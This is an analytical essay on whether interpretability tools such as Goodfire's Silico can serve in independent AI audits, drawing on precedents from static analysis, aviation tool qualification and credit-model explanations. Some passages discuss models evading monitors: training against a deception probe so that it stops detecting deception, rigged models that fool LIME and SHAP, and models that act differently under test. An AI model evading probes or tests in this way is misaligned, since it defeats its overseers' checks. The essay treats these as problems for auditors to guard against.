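In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names nine investors in that round and adds "and others". Anthropic isn't among the nine, but it still owns part of Goodfire unless it has sold its shares. Neither Goodfire nor Menlo Ventures has said how large Anthropic's stake is.

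This creates a conflict of interest in audits of both Anthropic and its competitors. If an auditor used Silico to clear one of Anthropic's models, critics could point out that Anthropic partly owns the tool's maker. OpenAI could raise the same objection if an auditor used Silico to accuse it. There is no evidence that an investor has influenced any of Goodfire's results, and a small shareholder may have little power to do so. But the AI Evaluator Forum asks in its letter that AI companies not own their evaluators, and an auditor could meet that condition while depending on a tool whose maker the auditee partly owns.

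Many of Goodfire's customers also build the models that an auditor would examine. In 2025 the company announced that it would work with developers of frontier models, and its partners now include Microsoft. Other customers, such as the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, use Goodfire to learn biology from scientific models, which are unlikely subjects for a safety audit. Evaluators have been customers too. Apollo Research was one, and the investment research firm Contrary Research lists Haize Labs, which tests models for weaknesses, as another early partner. Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo Research, also joined Goodfire.

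### What Goodfire's terms allow

Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* contain no ban on benchmarks or comparisons, which makes them more favourable to auditors than the analyzer licences. Customers own the reports and other outputs that they generate. Several other terms could still cause trouble in an audit:

- Customers may use Silico "solely for Customer's internal business purposes". Goodfire might accept that a public audit is an auditor's internal business, but the terms don't settle it.
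- Each side must keep the other's product information confidential, whether or not anyone has marked it as such. Goodfire could argue that this covers the false-alarm rate of one of its probes. The auditor could reply that the terms exempt information that a customer develops independently.
- When the contract ends, customers must delete or return everything that belongs to Goodfire, including any probes it supplied. A second auditor might then be unable to repeat the work.
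- Goodfire gets a permanent licence to use prompts, analyses and outputs to train and improve its platform, as long as it doesn't reveal the customer's identity or confidential information. An auditee may not want readings from its unreleased model used in this way.

Goodfire doesn't promise that results will be accurate, and it limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An auditor who published a false accusation because of a faulty probe could recover very little from Goodfire.

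An auditor can negotiate, because an individual order form overrides the standard terms. Goodfire has also accepted stricter limits in its *Master Services Agreement* for hosted services, where it promises not to train general-purpose models on customers' data. A free or cheap trial wouldn't be enough for an audit, since Goodfire's *Pilot Agreement* allows customers to use the software only to decide whether to buy it.

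### Training a model on the tool's readings

Goodfire's business is moving from inspecting models towards shaping them. Ember could already steer a finished model, but in its February 2026 announcement the company wrote that it was beginning to put more energy into training. Its home page now describes Silico as a "platform for intentional model design". The main example is a language model that Goodfire trained with interpretability tools to make fewer false statements. According to the home page, false statements fell by 58%, and each intervention cost about one-ninetieth as much as having another language model judge the answers.

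Some safety researchers object that training a model on a tool's readings can ruin the tool as an independent check. Suppose a test draws 100 deceptive replies from a model, and a probe flags 90 of them. The developer then trains the model with a penalty whenever the probe fires. In a repeat of the test, the probe flags only 9 replies. The model may now give 10 deceptive replies, of which the probe catches 9. Or it may still give 100, but represent deception in a way that the probe mostly can't detect. The probe's count is the same in both cases, so an auditor who relied on it would clear the model either way.

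Goodfire argues that training with interpretability tools is better than ordinary training, in which developers feed a model data and watch its overall scores, mostly without knowing what is changing inside it or why. With the tools, they can find the part of the model responsible for a behaviour and change it. This is a good argument, especially as a model can also learn to pass tests of its behaviour without losing the underlying fault. But it only addresses whether the tools make better models, and an auditor also needs to know whether the tools still work after they have been used in training. Goodfire reports that its model lost nothing on standard benchmarks, but these don't measure whether the tools still work.

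Developers could reduce the problem by keeping some probes out of training and telling auditors which signals they trained on. They could also run the training probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the new model's replies. Training then can't directly change the activations the probe measures, though the new model might still learn to write deceptive text that the probe scores as honest. An auditor would do best to build a separate probe from different examples and check its results against the model's behaviour.

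Vendors have a commercial incentive to use their best probes in training rather than reserve them for audits, because developers can pay them far more to improve a model than auditors can pay to inspect it.

### Auditors whom the auditee pays

Auditors depend on developers more directly than tool vendors do. Brundage and colleagues write that AI companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. A company that also chooses and pays its auditor can replace one it finds too strict.

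Accounting has long had this problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about as much from consulting and other work for the energy company Enron as it did from auditing it, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies.

An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence than a single scandal of how much the payment arrangement matters. Factories there chose and paid the private firms that measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Later it also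 paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't establish how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

In AI, the repeated measurements would be harder to copy than the central fund. A second inspector in Gujarat could visit the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, but a second AI auditor would need the same model version, access to its activations and a tool whose licence allowed the comparison.

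Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies, including requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and standardizing terms of engagement to make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. To cover tools as well, the disclosure would have to include who owns the vendor and what else the vendor sells to the company being audited. Disclosure costs almost nothing, but it only warns readers about a conflict of interest without removing it.

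Brundage and colleagues also want a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. The field is small, and people who know how to read a model's activations often learned it at the companies that an auditor would examine. Goodfire has drawn its team partly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A long cooling-off period would exclude some of the best candidates at a time when Brundage and colleagues say the number of auditors has to grow rapidly.

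They are less specific about payment, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A central fund like Gujarat's is the obvious candidate. Developers would pay into it according to their size, and the fund would assign auditors at random. But only a handful of organisations are qualified, so the fund would often pick one that already does other work for the developer.

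Finally, they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could ask to see the raw activations behind a finding and have someone else rerun the tool. It is probably the most useful of these remedies for interpretability evidence, because ordinary readers can't check a probe themselves and auditors would know that someone might check their work.

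### Whether free tools avoid the conflicts

A free product can carry the same restrictions as a paid one. The Coverity analyzer is free for open-source projects, but Black Duck's *Scan User Agreement* forbids them to disclose comparisons and treats the results as confidential. However, Black Duck may publish statistics about the quality of the projects' code.

Open-source tools avoid such terms, since anyone can test them and publish the results. Lipp and colleagues could therefore name the five free analyzers in their study, and readers know which versions they used. But not all the free analyzers were independent. Facebook develops Infer, and likely auditees also make several of the best free interpretability tools, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. An auditor can at least inspect and retrain these tools, which makes a bias harder to keep hidden.

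Maintenance is the bigger weakness. Coverity needed a full-time team to keep up with its customers' compilers, and paid for it from sales. Interpretability tools need new work for every model. Volunteers and short research grants can produce a good tool for one popular open model, but they are unlikely to keep it working on a series of private ones. The evaluators METR and Transluce operate without money from the companies they examine, and donors might support tools in the same way. A central fund for audits could also pay to maintain the tools, on condition that anyone may publish the tools' error rates.

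## How regulators have accepted analysis tools before

Public bodies have relied on commercial analysis tools before, despite the vendors' commercial interests. NASA ran Coverity's analyzer on Toyota's engine software for the US road-safety regulator, and aviation authorities accept a tool's report of no problems in place of human work. The closest precedent for AI audits is a test of commercial products that explain why a credit model rejected an applicant.

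### Toyota's throttle software

According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, members of Congress asked in February 2010 whether electronics or software could be making Toyotas accelerate unintentionally. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) brought in NASA engineers, who focused on the 2005 Camry. In that car, sensors read the accelerator pedal's position and software controls how far the throttle opens.

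NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, published in February 2011, describes the team's access as unrestricted. The software engineers worked from April to August 2010 in two offices that Toyota controlled, one at a law firm, and had agreed not to take source code away. Because they ran their tools on Toyota's computers, they encrypted the tools and their intermediate results. Toyota supplied the compiler it used, which probably spared NASA some of the trouble parsing code that Coverity had at customers' sites. The team met Toyota's engineers several times a day and made more than 100 formal requests, which staff in Japan worked on overnight.

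The team deliberately chose analyzers that nobody had used on this code. Toyota had used QAC, and a firm it hired had used Polyspace. The gcc compiler, with all its warnings switched on, produced 142 warnings. Coverity produced 418, half of them for unchecked return values. CodeSonar, GrammaTech's analyzer, produced 4,220 across the categories NASA lists. The figure of 2,272 in NASA's text covers only the largest category, global variables declared with different types. The team also ran Uno, a simpler research tool.

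The engineers checked the warnings against the source code and found none that could explain the accelerations. They also used a model checker, which explores every possible execution of a simplified model of the program. It found some potential faults, but all required unrealistic timing delays, and the engineers couldn't connect any of them to unintended acceleration.

NASA found no proof that the electronics caused the large throttle openings that drivers reported, and thought them an unlikely cause, but it cautioned that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, was less cautious, announcing that "the verdict is in" and that Toyotas had no electronic cause for unintended high-speed acceleration (quoted in Koopman, 2014).

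Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer, later examined the code for people suing Toyota. His team had about 18 months, compared with NASA's four. In slides from the trial, Barr (2013), in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, argues that NASA had relied on wrong information:

- Toyota told NASA that the program used at most 41% of its stack, the memory for functions in progress. Barr's figure was 94%. Toyota's calculation had left out about 350 functions and some of the operating system's own use.
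- NASA believed that the main processor's memory could correct flipped bits. Barr says it had no such protection.
- A second chip monitored the main processor. NASA never received that chip's source code.

Barr also describes a vehicle test in which one of the program's 24 tasks stopped running. With cruise control set to 68 mph, the car accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. He couldn't identify with certainty which defect had caused the crash in the lawsuit. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, the jury nevertheless awarded the plaintiffs $3 million in October 2013, and Toyota later settled roughly 250 or more other death and injury cases.

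Barr's findings didn't persuade NHTSA. In the Federal Register's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016), the agency wrote that the software theories did not identify a precise cause, that the experts had not reproduced the alleged defects in testing, and that simulating the supposed conditions had not produced sudden acceleration. It also quoted a 2013 admission by lawyers for Toyota owners that they could not reproduce the problem under driving conditions. NHTSA's earlier *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) cites a report in which the National Research Council considered the agency's decision to close its investigations justified.

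The two sides were partly talking about different incidents, so both could be right about the cases they had in mind. Barr used NHTSA's own definition of unintended acceleration, which covers any acceleration the driver did not purposely cause, and his test showed a car on cruise control speeding up from 68 mph. The petitions that NHTSA refused mostly concerned cars that surged at very low speed and whose brakes seemed to fail.

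The disagreement over what NASA knew matters more to an auditor. With more time, NASA could have calculated the stack figure itself, but no analysis of the source code would show whether the memory chips corrected errors. The missing monitor code is another example of Coverity's "No Check = No Bug", even though the investigators described their access as unrestricted. Readers were even worse off. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a critic of NHTSA, complained that the agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how the two agencies reached their conclusions.

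### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Manufacturers recalled these pumps 87 times from 2005 through 2009, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that many of the problems came from poor design and engineering. In 2010, the FDA launched an initiative to improve the pumps.

As part of the initiative, the FDA encouraged manufacturers to use static analysis, according to GrammaTech (2023), which sells an analyzer and so has an interest in the claim. The argument for static analysis is still sound, because modern pumps contain too much code for people to test or review every path. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research* also describes static analysis tools as readily available and increasingly common among device makers.

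In its final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), published four years after the draft, the FDA recommended that manufacturers include a safety assurance case when they submit a new or changed pump. According to RAPS's *Tired of Problems with Infusion Pumps*, each case must contain a claim about the device, an argument for the claim, and evidence for the argument. The FDA did not treat a clean report from an analyzer as sufficient for a pump to pass.

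Suppose a manufacturer claims that a pump's software never reads past the end of an array. A clean report from an analyzer is evidence for this, but the manufacturer also has to argue that the analyzer covered all the code and would have caught such an error. If the tool can miss errors, the manufacturer has to add tests or a manual review. This format would suit an interpretability finding because it separates what the tool measured from what the auditor infers.

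### How engineers qualify a tool

Aviation has the most detailed rules for deciding when a tool's result can replace human work. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-330 is its companion for tools. A company has to qualify a tool only when it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate an activity that DO-178C requires, without having engineers check every result.

The company then asks what the tool's failure could let through, and how much harm the aircraft software could do. Level A software could cause a catastrophe if it failed, while a failure at level D would have only minor effects. The answers determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

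| What the tool's failure could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the tool's result also justifies cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work cut | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For example, a company that writes level A software might want an analyzer's clean result to replace its engineers' manual code review for run-time errors such as division by zero. The analyzer can't put an error into the software, but it could miss one, so it falls in the last row, at TQL-5.

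The company first lists the errors the analyzer must detect, the parts of the C language it must handle, and the version, settings and computers the company will use. Then it runs the analyzer, in exactly that configuration, on small programs that contain each kind of error and on others that don't. It records the results, any known faults in the tool, and how the company's engineers will avoid them. Vendors sell kits of ready-made requirements and tests, but the company has to run the tests in its own environment.

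Now suppose the company also wants to drop some of its tests with extreme inputs, because the analyzer has already ruled out overflows. An error that the analyzer misses now has one less chance of being caught, so the same tool moves up a row, to TQL-4, and the company needs evidence about how the vendor specified and tested it. In either case, the qualification covers only the stated use on that project. A new version of the analyzer or a new kind of code requires a new assessment.

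The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, leads to a similar result. It bases the confidence required in a tool on whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and on how likely someone is to notice the tool's mistake. If later tests would almost certainly expose a division by zero that the analyzer missed, the company doesn't have to qualify the analyzer. If the analyzer's clean result is the last check before the car goes on sale, the analyzer needs the highest level of confidence. For the most safety-critical functions, the standard then highly recommends either validating the tool with tests or using one developed under a safety standard.

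Under both standards, false alarms hardly matter for this analyzer. An engineer will check each warning and dismiss the wrong ones, which costs money but doesn't endanger anyone. Google and Coverity mostly worried about false alarms because their users could stop reading the warnings. An auditor who relies on a clean probe result instead of reading 10,000 transcripts is in the aviation company's position and has to worry about misses. But the company can easily test for misses by writing a program that divides by zero, while the auditor has to train a model to behave deceptively and hope that it resembles a naturally deceptive one.

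### NIST's public tests

Independent figures on how many flaws a tool misses are hard to get when its licence forbids benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has dealt with this since 2008 by inviting tool makers to its Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE). NIST chooses the programs, the tool makers run their tools on them and send in the reports, and NIST researchers check a sample by hand. NIST doesn't rank the tools, which makes it easier for tool makers to agree to take part.

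NIST has tested tools on several kinds of program. Some are real programs with known vulnerabilities. These are realistic but may have other flaws that nobody has found, so a warning that matches no known vulnerability may still be correct. The Juliet suite, which the US National Security Agency created, has tens of thousands of small artificial programs with planted flaws, along with corrected versions. Researchers can therefore measure both misses and false alarms, which isn't possible with AuditBench's models. But the programs are much simpler than real software, so tools may find their flaws more easily. As a compromise, NIST later also used large real programs with inserted bugs. A separate track covers sound analyzers, and a single incorrect finding disqualifies a tool from it.

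In SATE, different tools have repeatedly reported mostly different problems. NASA found the same when it analyzed the Camry code. The warnings from Coverity and CodeSonar did not overlap significantly, which NASA took as a strong reason to use more than one tool.

A small overlap can also mean that both tools are missing many flaws. Suppose one tool finds 40 real flaws in a program and another finds 30, with 10 in common. The second tool found a quarter of the first tool's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, the program has about 120, and the two tools together found only 60. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in the next catch. The estimate is too high if the tools tend to find different kinds of flaw, and too low if they tend to miss the same ones. An auditor with two interpretability tools could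 make the same calculation from confirmed findings, but the estimate would be very rough with only a handful of them.

### Explanations of credit decisions

The credit industry has already tested commercial explanation products under particular laws. In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant has to give the principal reasons, and the regulations discourage giving more than four. Those reasons are fairly easy to identify in a traditional scoring model with a few inputs. A machine-learning model may use hundreds, so lenders buy software that picks out the inputs responsible for a decision.

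*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) evaluated such software from seven companies: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran the study with researchers at Stanford. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard centre, but none of the seven companies was named among the study's principal supporters. The researchers wrote that they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of its kind.

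The researchers trained four credit models on records from a major credit bureau. The two complex ones used 652 input features. The researchers counted an applicant as rejected if the main model gave a probability of default above 10%. They asked the companies to identify the four features that had driven each rejection for 3,000 rejected applicants. Five companies did this, and the researchers added four versions of free tools to the comparison.

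Most of the products used one of two methods. SHAP divides among the features the difference between an applicant's score and a typical score, based on how much each feature contributes when combined with the others. LIME makes small changes to the applicant's data, measures how the score changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

Nobody knew the true reasons for each rejection, so the researchers used two indirect tests of fidelity, meaning how well the four features accounted for the model's decision. Suppose a tool lists late payments, high card balances, recent applications and a short credit history as the reasons for a rejection. In the first test, the researchers looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on those four features. If the model accepted that applicant, something else must have mattered. In the second test, they improved the rejected applicant's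 values on the four features and checked how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests with four features picked at random.

| | SHAP, ranked by raw values | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants accepted, complex models (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Similar applicants accepted, simple logistic model (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Applicants accepted after improving the four features, complex models | 13% | 3% | 2% |

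SHAP worked well on the complex models, while LIME was only slightly better than picking features at random. A lender using the LIME-based product would have sent applicants plausible reasons that often had little to do with the decision, and neither the lender nor the applicants could have noticed this by reading them.

The settings also affected the results. Two of the SHAP tools ranked features by absolute value, ignoring whether a feature had raised or lowered the risk, so a feature that had helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for the rejection. With these tools, the model accepted roughly 15% to 24% of the similar applicants. An auditor who reported only "we used SHAP" would leave out how the features were ranked.

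The study also measured consistency by counting how many of their four features two tools had in common. On the complex models, two SHAP tools that used raw values agreed on an average of 1.8 features, and two LIME tools on 0.3. Much of the disagreement among the good tools was about closely related features, such as different measures of late payment. Grouping the features into 14 broader categories raised the SHAP tools' agreement to 2.25. Using only four categories raised it to 3.1, but with so few categories tools will often agree by chance. Blattner and colleagues point out that agreement is only desirable among accurate tools.

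Accurate explanations were not always useful. Improving the features that the best tools identified usually wasn't enough to get an applicant accepted, because the models used hundreds of features, each with a small effect. Some companies also recommended dropping the few features that contributed most to racial disparities, but this hardly made the models fairer and made their predictions significantly worse. Methods that searched automatically for a fairer model did much better.

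The study has other limits. Without known right answers, the researchers could compare tools with one another and with random choices, but couldn't calculate any tool's error rate. Their models were less refined than those lenders use, and the credit bureau required them to hide some features' names, which kept companies from applying their knowledge of lending. The results are grouped by method, not by product, so a lender can learn that raw SHAP values did well, but not which of the seven companies to buy from.

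Regulators have done little more than require that explanation methods be accurate, without defining accuracy. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders that they must validate the accuracy of the methods they use to explain complex models. Blattner and colleagues note that the bureau didn't specify how, and they offer their own tests as a starting point for lenders and regulators. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) followed their study and analyzed how market practices and regulation should adjust to machine learning.

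Using tools for analyzing credit models was easier than using interpretability tools is now. Each feature in a credit model has a meaning before anyone runs the tool, because a person chose to record it. An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also has to check whether the features' labels are accurate.

### When explanations disagree or mislead

Other research gives further reasons to test explanation methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular methods often disagree about which features matter, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. An auditor who can select a method after seeing the results can therefore often determine the audit's conclusion.

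A developer can also deliberately build a model that misleads these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues built models that based decisions on race when given real people's records, while the explanations pointed to harmless features. Both methods work by feeding the model altered data, and the altered records often look unlike any real person's. The rigged models detected such records and did not use race to decide them. Language models that behave differently when they detect a test raise the same difficulty, but here the behaviour misled the explanation tools themselves.

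*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) reported a simpler failure in methods that highlight the parts of a picture an image classifier supposedly relied on. Some methods highlighted much the same parts even when the classifier's weights were random. Heap and colleagues later used random weights to test SAEs.

### What the accepted uses shared

People trusted the tools most when they had agreed on exactly what to look for. Aviation engineers know what division by zero is, and Blattner and colleagues could say what it would mean for four features to explain a rejection. In the Toyota case, NHTSA and Barr shared a definition of unintended acceleration, but it described the car's behavior and didn't specify a fault for an analyzer to look for.

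Regulators also accepted each tool for a stated use, not in general. An analyzer qualified to replace one review needs more evidence before its user can also drop a set of tests. Likewise, the credit tools that identified the reasons for a rejection well gave poor guidance on making a model fairer. A vendor who shows that a probe finds transcripts worth reading has not shown that an auditor can skip the rest.

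Someone other than the vendor usually did the testing, though their independence varied. NIST and the Stanford researchers chose their own test cases, while an aviation company may run tests that the vendor wrote. Running those tests still shows that the tool works in the company's own configuration, which the vendor can't establish from outside.

Finally, people confirmed what the tools reported. NASA's engineers checked warnings against the source code before drawing conclusions from them, and none of these bodies treated an unchecked warning as a finding. Clean results are harder to confirm because there is no warning to check. These bodies accepted a clean result in place of a person's work only from the qualified analyzer, and only for errors that its user had already shown it could detect.

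## What an audit-grade tool would have to show

How good a tool has to be depends on what an auditor uses it for. An auditor can use it to find leads and publish only what other methods then confirm. An auditor who already has evidence of a problem can cite the tool's result to corroborate it. The most demanding use is to cite a clean result as evidence that a model doesn't have a problem.

No standard yet sets thresholds for interpretability tools in audits, so the thresholds in the table are proposals. The last column shows how far Silico, Goodfire's current product, meets each condition.

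| Condition | Test | Threshold | Uses that need it | Silico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use and property | Two people apply the vendor's written definition to the same 100 cases | They agree on at least 95 | Corroboration, absence | Not met: Goodfire lists uses for model builders, not auditors |
| Measured error rates | Blind trial on models the vendor did not build | No alarms on 59 clean models; for absence, also 59 of 59 flaws found | Corroboration, absence | Nothing published |
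| Confirmation by a second method | Look for the problem in the model's behaviour or training data | At least one check that doesn't use activations | All three | Partly met: can trace behaviour to training data |
| Repeatable results | Rerun the same version, then run a new version on the same model | Same findings from the same version; less than 5% churn from a new one | Corroboration, absence | Nothing published |
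| Access to the deployed model | Compare digital fingerprints of the audited and deployed weights | Exact match | Corroboration, absence | Can be met: runs on a developer's own computers |
| Freedom to publish | Read the contract | No vendor veto over findings or error rates | All three | Partly met: no ban on comparisons, but broad confidentiality terms |
| Disclosed financial ties | Check the vendor's owners and customers against the auditee and its rivals | Every tie, with its size | Corroboration, absence | Partly met: Goodfire names Anthropic as an investor but not the size of its stake |
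| Preserved versions and logs | A second auditor repeats a finding from the archive | Five years | Corroboration, absence | Not met: standard terms make customers delete Goodfire's probes when the contract ends |

If two people disagree on more than 5 cases in 100, nobody can tell whether a tool with a 5% error rate is wrong in those cases. The second method must not use activations, because two tools that do can share mistakes. The weights must match exactly, because even compression can change a probe's readings. Readers need both the findings and the error rates, so the vendor must not be able to block either. The vendor should disclose every financial tie, because nobody knows how small a stake must be to be harmless. A new California law, SB 813, requires state-designated auditors to keep for five years anything they redact from their annual reports.

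### What each use requires

A tool that only supplies leads can be wrong most of the time, as long as the auditor has the resources to check them, because readers rely only on the evidence that confirms the problem. The auditor could run it on an earlier version of the model and confirm the lead on the deployed one. The licence still matters, because a ban like the one in Black Duck's terms on publishing anything that results from using the tool would also cover the confirmed finding.

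For corroboration, the false-alarm rate matters more than the miss rate. With d for the fraction of real problems the tool catches and a for its false-alarm rate, an alarm changes the odds of a problem like this:

```
new odds = old odds × d / a
```

Suppose an auditor has questioned a model and thinks it is 50% likely to have a problem. If a tool catches half of real problems and flags 5% of sound models, an alarm multiplies the odds of a problem by ten, raising the probability to 91%. If the tool flagged 25% of sound models, an alarm would raise it only to 67%. This calculation assumes that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the auditor's other evidence. If an odd writing style made the model's replies look evasive and also set off the tool, the auditor would be counting the same evidence twice.

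To certify that a behaviour is absent, an auditor needs a tool that meets every condition in the table, above all a low miss rate. The second method also has to find nothing, so the auditor still has to test the model's behaviour. The vendor has to supply the version of the tool that passed the trial, because a copy with the harmful features filtered out, like the public version of Ember, could easily miss malicious behaviour.

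### Why results may not repeat

Coverity tried to keep churn below 5% per release, banned random search, and put a lot of work into remembering users' decisions. According to Bessey and colleagues, once a user had marked a report as true or false, the software reapplied that label whenever the report recurred, even if the surrounding code had changed. An auditor would want this too, so that a feature the team investigated and dismissed last year doesn't return as a new alarm.

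Retraining an SAE can make this impossible. Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds, then matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and counted a feature as shared if it scored at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a very small model, and only 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features.

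Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine SAEs for the small model, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap between SAEs was lower for larger SAEs and increased with longer training.

SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on total feature strength, as in the formula given earlier, also shared more features across training runs than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier researchers had found over 90% agreement between smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a ReLU SAE, so a retrained copy might share more than 30% of its features, but Goodfire gives no figure.

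A larger experiment had more encouraging results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE, though most features reappeared either nearly every time or hardly ever. The threshold for a match was the same, so the figure is probably higher because the model and SAEs were smaller.

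Removing the features that hardly ever reappeared did less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though four times as many were removed. But this is an average over ordinary text, and the unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. An auditor may be looking for rare misbehavior, and a feature with little effect on average could still matter a great deal in a conversation where the model misbehaves.

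A good label doesn't guarantee a stable feature. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for accuracy, but its counterpart in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, and the two features had a similarity of only 0.10. GPT-5 could still tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy from their labels alone, because the unstable ones more often concerned punctuation or fragments of words.

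An auditor can avoid this variation by keeping one SAE and never retraining it, but its readings could still depend on the seed used to train it. To check, the auditor could train five more SAEs with different seeds and see whether the suspicious feature appears in all five. A feature with a 50% chance of reappearing in each SAE would pass this test only about 3% of the time. A vendor could also select recurring features before an audit. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, kept those most likely to recur, and built new SAEs that reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

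A feature that fails the test may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, taken together, occupied much the same region of activation space across seeds. Each SAE apparently divides up that region differently. The auditor should also check whether each SAE leads to the same conclusion, perhaps through different features. Coverity measured churn in findings, which may stay the same when features change, so 30% agreement between features doesn't mean 70% churn by that measure. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for an interpretability tool.

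### Labels, agents and withdrawn services

New labels can change what an auditor investigates, even if the SAE is frozen. Claude wrote the labels for Goodfire's early SAE, and Goodfire admits that these labels often fail for the most influential features, because many of them fire on punctuation or special tokens. Claude describes the token and misses the information the feature carries about the context. A newer version of Claude or a different sample of texts could produce a different label for the same feature.

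Goodfire's stricter check on its labels would also work as a test of repeatability. A language model is given a label and four texts and must pick the one that activates the feature, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The other three texts come from features with similar labels. An auditor could have two different models label the same feature, then test whether both labels pick out the same texts.

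AI agents add variation of their own. In AuditBench, the agent with Goodfire's SAE identified the model that was sceptical of AI legislation in 8 of 16 runs. If two auditors each ran that agent once, they would disagree half the time. Running it more often helps, but also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose the agent finds a certain flaw in half of its runs and reports the same flaw in 5% of runs on a sound model:

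| Rule for five runs | Flawed model flagged | Sound model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one run reports the flaw | 97% | 23% |
| At least two runs report it | 81% | 2% |
| At least three runs report it | 50% | 0.1% |

The figures assume that the runs are independent. An auditor has to choose the rule before seeing any results, because an auditor who ran the agent until it found something would eventually flag almost any model. Once an agent has found something, the auditor can save the experiment as an ordinary script, so that a second auditor can repeat it without needing another agent to rediscover it. This is probably as close as an agent-based tool can get to Coverity's ban on randomness.

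A hosted service can change or disappear, as Ember did. By April 2025 Goodfire was also using the name for a general platform that covered many models, so an audit report that named only "Ember" would leave readers unsure which product the auditor had used. Readers could still reproduce the original readings from the weights Goodfire published, but not necessarily the labels.

For a paid tool, the contract should let the auditor or a neutral third party keep a working copy of everything used to produce a finding, including the tool's weights, labels, alarm thresholds, settings and logs. If the tool's agent runs on another company's model, the vendor can't promise that the model will stay available, so the saved scripts matter even more.

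### An acceptance test

A fairly simple trial can show that a tool rarely misses planted flaws. Suppose the tool really detects a fraction d of them and faces n independent cases. The chance that it finds them all is dⁿ:

```
0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051
0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048
```

A tool that detects 95% of flaws or fewer has less than a 5% chance of finding all 59 flaws in a trial. If a tool finds all 59, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of such flaws. A tool that misses even one fails the trial. A trial that allows one miss needs 93 flaws, and the testers have to choose between the two versions beforehand.

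A tool needs to be much better than 95% to pass reliably:

| True detection rate | Chance of finding all 59 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

A mediocre tool could still pass the test if the vendor tried repeatedly. A tool with a true rate of 95% would have a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The testers should therefore use new cases each time and publish every attempt.

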